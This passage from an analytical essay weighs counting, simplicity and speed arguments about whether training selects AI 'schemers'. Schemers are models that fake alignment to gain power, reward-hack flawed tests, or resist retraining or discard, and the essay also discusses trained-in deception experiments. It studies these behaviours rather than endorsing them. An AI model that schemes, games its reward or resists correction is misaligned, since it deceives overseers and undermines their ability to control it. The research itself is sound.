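1. To earn high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

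The second premise holds only if scheming would help a model achieve its goal. In the most common story, a model that wants paperclips performs well in training because training would otherwise change its goal. But it would behave the same way if it wanted something else, so the reward doesn't keep the goal fixed. The goal might then drift, an objection Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. A model that expects its goal to drift has less reason to protect it by scheming. Some motives for scheming would survive drift, such as wanting AIs in general to gain power, but they require more specific goals, so the argument can count fewer goals.

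The strict counting argument turns a count of models into a probability, which works if all the models that earn high reward are about equally likely. Carlsmith doubts this, because SGD might actively favor one kind of model, and puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so unless we know why training would avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. Carlsmith admits that this version is "not especially principled". It gives no number, which makes it harder to refute than the strict version but also less informative.

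### The same count for addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied to Carlsmith with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but a network that has only memorized its training examples can give any output there. So more networks that memorize fit the training data than networks that generalize, and by Carlsmith's reasoning SGD should select one that memorizes.

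They work out the numbers for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Belrose and Pope's software could not compute the share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right. Calculated with logarithms, the share is about 1 in 10^185,000,000, yet the real network generalized.

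The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better. Yet networks can represent the bad functions, since Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close in weight space to the one SGD normally finds, which was 98.5% accurate on new data in their example. So SGD does not choose evenly among the functions that fit, as the networks with seven-digit inputs also showed.

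The strict argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely unless we have a reason to favor some of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, and ask whether it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability depends on how we draw the chord:

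| Method | Probability that the chord is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity. Likewise, spreading probability evenly over goals, policies or weights could give a different probability of scheming in each case.

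A commenter on that post argues that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any natural space of goals. The post's author replies that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. But evolution produced many such animals with legs, because selection favored them. The analogy shows that an outcome can be likely even if it makes up a tiny share of the possibilities, but not that training selects for friendly goals.

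Carlsmith has also replied to the parody with an analogy. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to guess that he went to a Chinese restaurant. If we then learn that he recently played golf, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we shouldn't change that guess much. In the same way, we can't infer from SGD's bias toward generalizing over memorizing whether it also favors honest models over schemers. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it isn't a network that memorizes.

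Carlsmith is right that these are separate preferences, but the restaurant example makes counting seem more reliable than it is. A town has many Chinese restaurants partly because many people eat at them, so the number of restaurants is evidence about customers. The number of goals we can list is not similar evidence about training.

The CoinRun agents illustrate both sides of the dispute. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to make them seek it. A plain count would have predicted failure, because astronomically many other policies also fit those levels. But a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was during training, so moving the coin could not distinguish it from an agent that simply wanted the coin.

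### Counting with weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a similar counting argument in a talk, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the ways of implementing each function. Hubinger's example is a set of dots on a straight line. A huge number of programs compute the line, because one can add irrelevant code to the shortest one without changing what it does. A count of functions leaves these programs out and includes the line only once, alongside a great many functions that memorize the dots and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

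Suppose every program is 100 bits long and the computer ignores whatever follows a stop command. If the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs compute it. If a rule that memorizes the dots takes 60 bits, only 2^40 programs compute it. With 2^30 such rules, there are 2^70 memorizing programs, and a random program that fits the dots is about 1,000 times as likely to compute the line as to memorize the dots. With 2^50 such rules, it would be about 1,000 times as likely to memorize them. A weighted count can therefore predict generalization, but only if the extra weight on simple functions makes up for their small number.

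The same method can favor schemers. Suppose 20 bits of an AI's program specify its goal, all but one of the possible settings give it a long-term goal that leads to scheming, and every setting earns the same reward. Schemers then outnumber non-schemers by about a million to one. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post points out that counting and simplicity are the same argument in such a case, because a design that leaves the goal open takes 20 fewer bits to specify than one that fixes it.

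Belrose replied that priors over programs for an idealized computer tell us little about neural networks. Training adjusts the weights of a network whose size, structure and running time stay the same, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that the programs were only an illustration, and that one should substitute the most realistic prior that still allows theoretical reasoning.

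Belrose suggested using the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks as the prior. Mingard and colleagues had already used it to predict what SGD finds. Hubinger agreed that this was the right kind of prior but said it was hard to connect to something like deception. Neither of them did the calculation in that exchange. Both accept that the actual network's prior matters, and without it, the claim that more weight settings lead to scheming than to honesty is a guess.

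Hubinger expects more from experiments than from theory. Hubinger and other researchers trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them ordinary safety training. The larger models kept reasoning deceptively, while the smaller ones did not. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the team had directly trained the deception into the models. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about how hard deception is to remove than about whether training would select it in the first place.

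### How much a million goals are worth

A simple calculation shows why an unweighted count can't settle the question. Suppose that training finds solutions in proportion to the share of weight space they occupy, and that there are N schemer goals for every alternative. Let V_S be the average share of weight space for one schemer goal, and V_A the share for the alternative. Then

log₂ [P(schemer) / P(alternative)] = log₂ N + log₂ (V_S / V_A)

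If N is a million, the first term is about 20 bits. The second term could be far larger. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random weights would nearly reproduce Pythia 31M's predictions with a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits.

By itself, this figure doesn't count against scheming, because only the difference between schemers and the alternative matters. The table shows how the odds change if a typical schemer goal takes slightly more or fewer bits than the alternative:

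| Extra bits for a schemer goal | Share of 1.2 billion bits | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| −120 | one ten-millionth | 10^42 to 1 for scheming |
| 0 | none | a million to 1 for scheming |
| 20 | one sixty-millionth | about even |
| 120 | one ten-millionth | 10^30 to 1 against scheming |

A difference of one part in ten million could therefore cancel the million goals many times over, or make them unnecessary. Current volume estimates are far too coarse to detect such a difference, so they can't support or refute the counting argument. Rounding 3.6 × 10^8 to two digits can by itself hide up to 17 million bits, and the method tends to underestimate volumes by an unknown amount. Pythia 31M is also a text predictor, not a goal-directed agent, so we don't know how large the figures would be for the AIs Carlsmith has in mind.

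### The simplicity argument

According to the simplicity argument, training favors schemers if SGD is biased toward simple goals. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so SGD can select a very simple one and still get good performance. A non-schemer's goal has to match the reward, so it may need to be complicated.

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith warns that people often use "simple" to mean "probable". If 1,000 people are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so some would call it the simpler hypothesis. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. It can't support a claim about scheming, because we would need to know that scheming is probable before calling it simple. Belrose and Pope make the same objection, which resembles Sterkenburg's point that every probability distribution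 corresponds to some measure of simplicity.

A substantive argument needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the probability. Carlsmith considers two. Rewriting simplicity is measured by the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it depends on the language chosen. Parameter simplicity is measured roughly by the number of weights the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity because weights are a resource SGD actually has to work with.

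SGD may select for simplicity in one or both senses. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more of them free for other tasks, which should raise the reward. Carlsmith also cites work by Mingard and colleagues on the simplicity bias of random networks. But the optimizer matters too, as the experiment with the revealing pixel showed.

### How large the advantage could be

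Hubinger's version of the argument divides an AI into a model of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. If schemers and non-schemers differ only in the goal, the schemer's advantage is the number of weights it saves in representing the goal. Carlsmith tries to put a limit on this number.

Suppose a network has a trillion weights and uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty. If it knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million weights on average. A schemer that lacked the concept of honesty would then save at most about a millionth of the network's capacity.

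To pass as honest, a schemer needs to understand honesty as well as an honest model does. It can therefore be simpler only in the connection from that concept to its motives, which Carlsmith compares to a pointer. Suppose 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, could become goals. Labels of 50 bits are enough to tell them all apart. If the simplest goal for a non-schemer has a label of average length, and each bit takes one weight, a schemer needs at most 50 fewer weights, or one part in 20 billion of the network.

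Carlsmith concludes from this that the advantage is probably very small. That is right if simplicity matters because it frees weights for other uses. But if simplicity matters because it raises a goal's prior probability, we shouldn't compare the saving with the size of the network. If each bit halves the prior probability, 50 bits give odds of about 10^15 to 1 between goals that fit equally well. The odds could be even larger under singular learning theory. If 50 extra weights each need a precise value, they add 25 to the learning coefficient, which changes the log odds by about 345 nats with a million examples.

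The same reasoning makes the advantage easy to reverse. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to escape human control. If this takes more than 50 additional weights, the schemer is more complex overall, even though its goal is simpler. Hubinger excludes this possibility by dividing the AI into three parts and assuming that only the goals differ.

The argument also implies, strangely, that if SGD is strongly biased toward simple goals and a schemer could have any of them, training should produce the simplest long-term goal there is. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that learned to collect gold coins comes to want as much hydrogen as possible, because "hydrogen" is the simplest goal in its model of the world. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions. One could reply that goals related to the training task are simpler for the network to adopt, but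 that would make the intended goal simpler too.

Belrose and Pope think what we know about neural networks counts against scheming. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. They also note that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could succeed. This is relevant evidence, but ordinary tasks also require large responses to small cues. For example, a single "not" can reverse an instruction, and capable language models usually interpret it correctly.

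They also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that a simplicity bias should favor memorizing, since a network that memorizes could compute something very simple, such as a constant, on all new inputs. Carlsmith replies convincingly that a function that fits complicated training data and then switches to a constant everywhere else isn't simple as a whole, because it needs a rule for when to switch. However, this raises a similar question about schemers, which also need a rule for when to stop cooperating.

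### Motives that earn the same reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares scheming with other motives that could lead an AI to perform just as well in training. It builds on the behavioral selection model, which the same author introduced in December 2025. That model describes an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence the AI's actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A pattern's fitness is how much the actions it causes contribute to its influence on the AI after training.

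Estimating a motive's fitness means working out which actions it would lead to and how those actions would affect the motive's later influence. Suppose a coding AI is rewarded for the number of tests it passes, and some of the tests contain mistakes. An AI that wants only to write correct code will fail those tests, so this motive is less fit than wanting to pass every test. The motive the developers intended may therefore not be the fittest when the reward is flawed.

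Three families of motive can reach maximum fitness in this model:

| Family | What the AI wants | Reasons to expect it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | reward, or continued influence on the AI's behavior | one goal works in every situation, with little extra reasoning | few goals are of this kind |
| Schemer | something that its influence will later help to bring about | one goal works in every situation, and very many goals qualify | needs extra reasoning about its long-term goal |
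| Mixture of motives | several narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader | each motive can act as a quick habit | needs more motives, and copes worse with new situations |

All three can produce the same behavior during training. Afterwards, a schemer may try to take power, while a mixture of motives may only keep passing tests and pleasing graders. The behavioral selection model uses the term "implicit priors" for the factors other than fitness that affect which of them training produces. These include the habits learned in pretraining, simplicity, speed and the number of goals in each family. A commenter objected that the number of goals matters only if it is grounded in the network's actual prior. The same objection applies to Carlsmith's strict argument, and the behavioral selection model doesn't answer it, because it lists the priors without measuring them.

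Training can select a motive with high prior probability over a fitter one, because fitness works roughly like the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways to cheat that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

Ties can also occur within a family. Redwood Research distinguishes an AI that wants reward for the whole episode from one that cares only about the return that follows its current action. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case both motives lead to the same actions and training doesn't select between them. The difference could matter for safety, because an AI that cares about only one action at a time would find it hard to plan a takeover.

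Developers may be able to use tests to distinguish some goals that fit training equally well. In an "honest test", they truthfully offer the AI full control of its own reward in an isolated setting and see whether it accepts. An AI that wants only immediate reward should accept if it trusts the developers. A schemer should decline, as should a fitness-seeker that wants above all to remain in use, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain or discard it. If developers keep training until no AI accepts, they may select for motives that are harder to detect. In that case, the selection after training would matter more than any prior.

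A later clarification of the behavioral selection model says that motives that produce the same behavior in training are worth distinguishing because they predict different behavior in new situations. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. A capable AI might reflect on its motives and change them, and this could be the main influence on what it ends up wanting. Motives could also change during use, as copies of an AI communicate and store memories. We might then learn little about the AI's eventual goals from a prior on the network's weights, even if that prior accurately predicted the result of training.

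### Whether speed is a prior

Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure. But Carlsmith also allows that it could be too small to matter compared with the other influences on training.

One objection to calling this a speed prior is that slowness counts against a motive only if it lowers the reward, which would make speed a selection pressure rather than a prior. A reply defending the behavioral selection model accepts this for some cases, such as a penalty for long answers. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential reasoning steps it can do before producing each word. SGD might also favor shorter chains of computation for reasons unrelated to reward. Both effects would be part of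 the prior.

The distinction determines whether schemers and non-schemers tie. If the extra reasoning lowers a schemer's performance, the tie breaks, and more training data will count against scheming. For example, if a schemer has a 50-bit (about 35-nat) advantage in prior probability but its log-likelihood is 0.0001 nats lower per example, about 350,000 independent examples would cancel the advantage. If the extra reasoning doesn't reduce reward, the advantage remains.

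Training might also remove the extra reasoning, which Redwood Research describes as a rule to seek reward only as long as doing so serves the long-term goal. If that condition never affects the AI's behavior during training, it might disappear and leave an AI that simply wants reward. The dark-pixel example suggests that this would require weight decay, since SGD alone left the unused weights for those pixels unchanged. Even with weight decay, the condition might survive if it shares weights with reasoning that the AI does use.

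### What each argument takes for granted

The inference from weights to goals had four links: weights shape the function prior, training follows it, and it decides among equal-fit solutions and so among goals. Each of the arguments about scheming assumes at least one of these links without evidence:

| Argument | Link | Unsupported assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting | goals | Every goal has about the same prior probability. |
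| Hazy counting | equal fit | Schemers earn as much reward as the alternatives, despite their extra reasoning. |
| Counting weighted by program length | function prior, training | Networks favor the functions that short programs compute, and SGD follows this preference. |
| Simplicity | goals | An AI with a simpler goal computes a function that training favors. |
| Cost of extra reasoning | equal fit | The cost is large enough to break the tie. |
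| Behavioral selection | function prior, training | The implicit priors point in the suggested directions, and training follows them. |

The strict counting argument doesn't use the function prior, under which a single goal could have more probability than a million others combined. Hazy counting doesn't assign equal probabilities, but it still depends on the assumption that schemers are serious competitors on reward. Our ignorance of the first two links is also used as a reason for concern, which is sensible as a precaution but doesn't give a probability.

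Weighted counting depends most on the link between the prior and training. Peleg and Hein changed SGD's results by rescaling the starting weights, without changing the function prior, so even a correct count of weight settings would not be enough to predict what SGD does.

The simplicity argument has better evidence for its first link than the other arguments do, since random networks do favor simple functions. But the experiments that show this measured the complexity of networks' outputs, not of their goals. A perfect schemer and a training saint give the same answers on the training inputs, so their outputs there are equally complex. They differ on other inputs, where the schemer's behavior could be more complex even if its goal can be stated in a single word.

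Belrose and Pope's conclusion, that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, depends on the same link. Their evidence that networks generalize well refutes the assumption that all functions are equally likely, but to reach 0.1% they also need to show that the preference for functions that generalize works against schemers. They argue that it does. On their view, a goal is only a way of describing patterns of behavior, so a system that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters.

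They compare this to a frog that snaps at flies. Its evolution may not determine whether it is aiming at flies or at small black dots, and as long as most of the dots are flies, the frog eats well either way. Carlsmith objects that people do have goals that explain their behavior, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. The frog's two possible goals would also lead to different behavior in a room full of black dots that aren't flies. For a schemer, the equivalent would be its first real chance to take power, and training on other situations may not determine what it does then.
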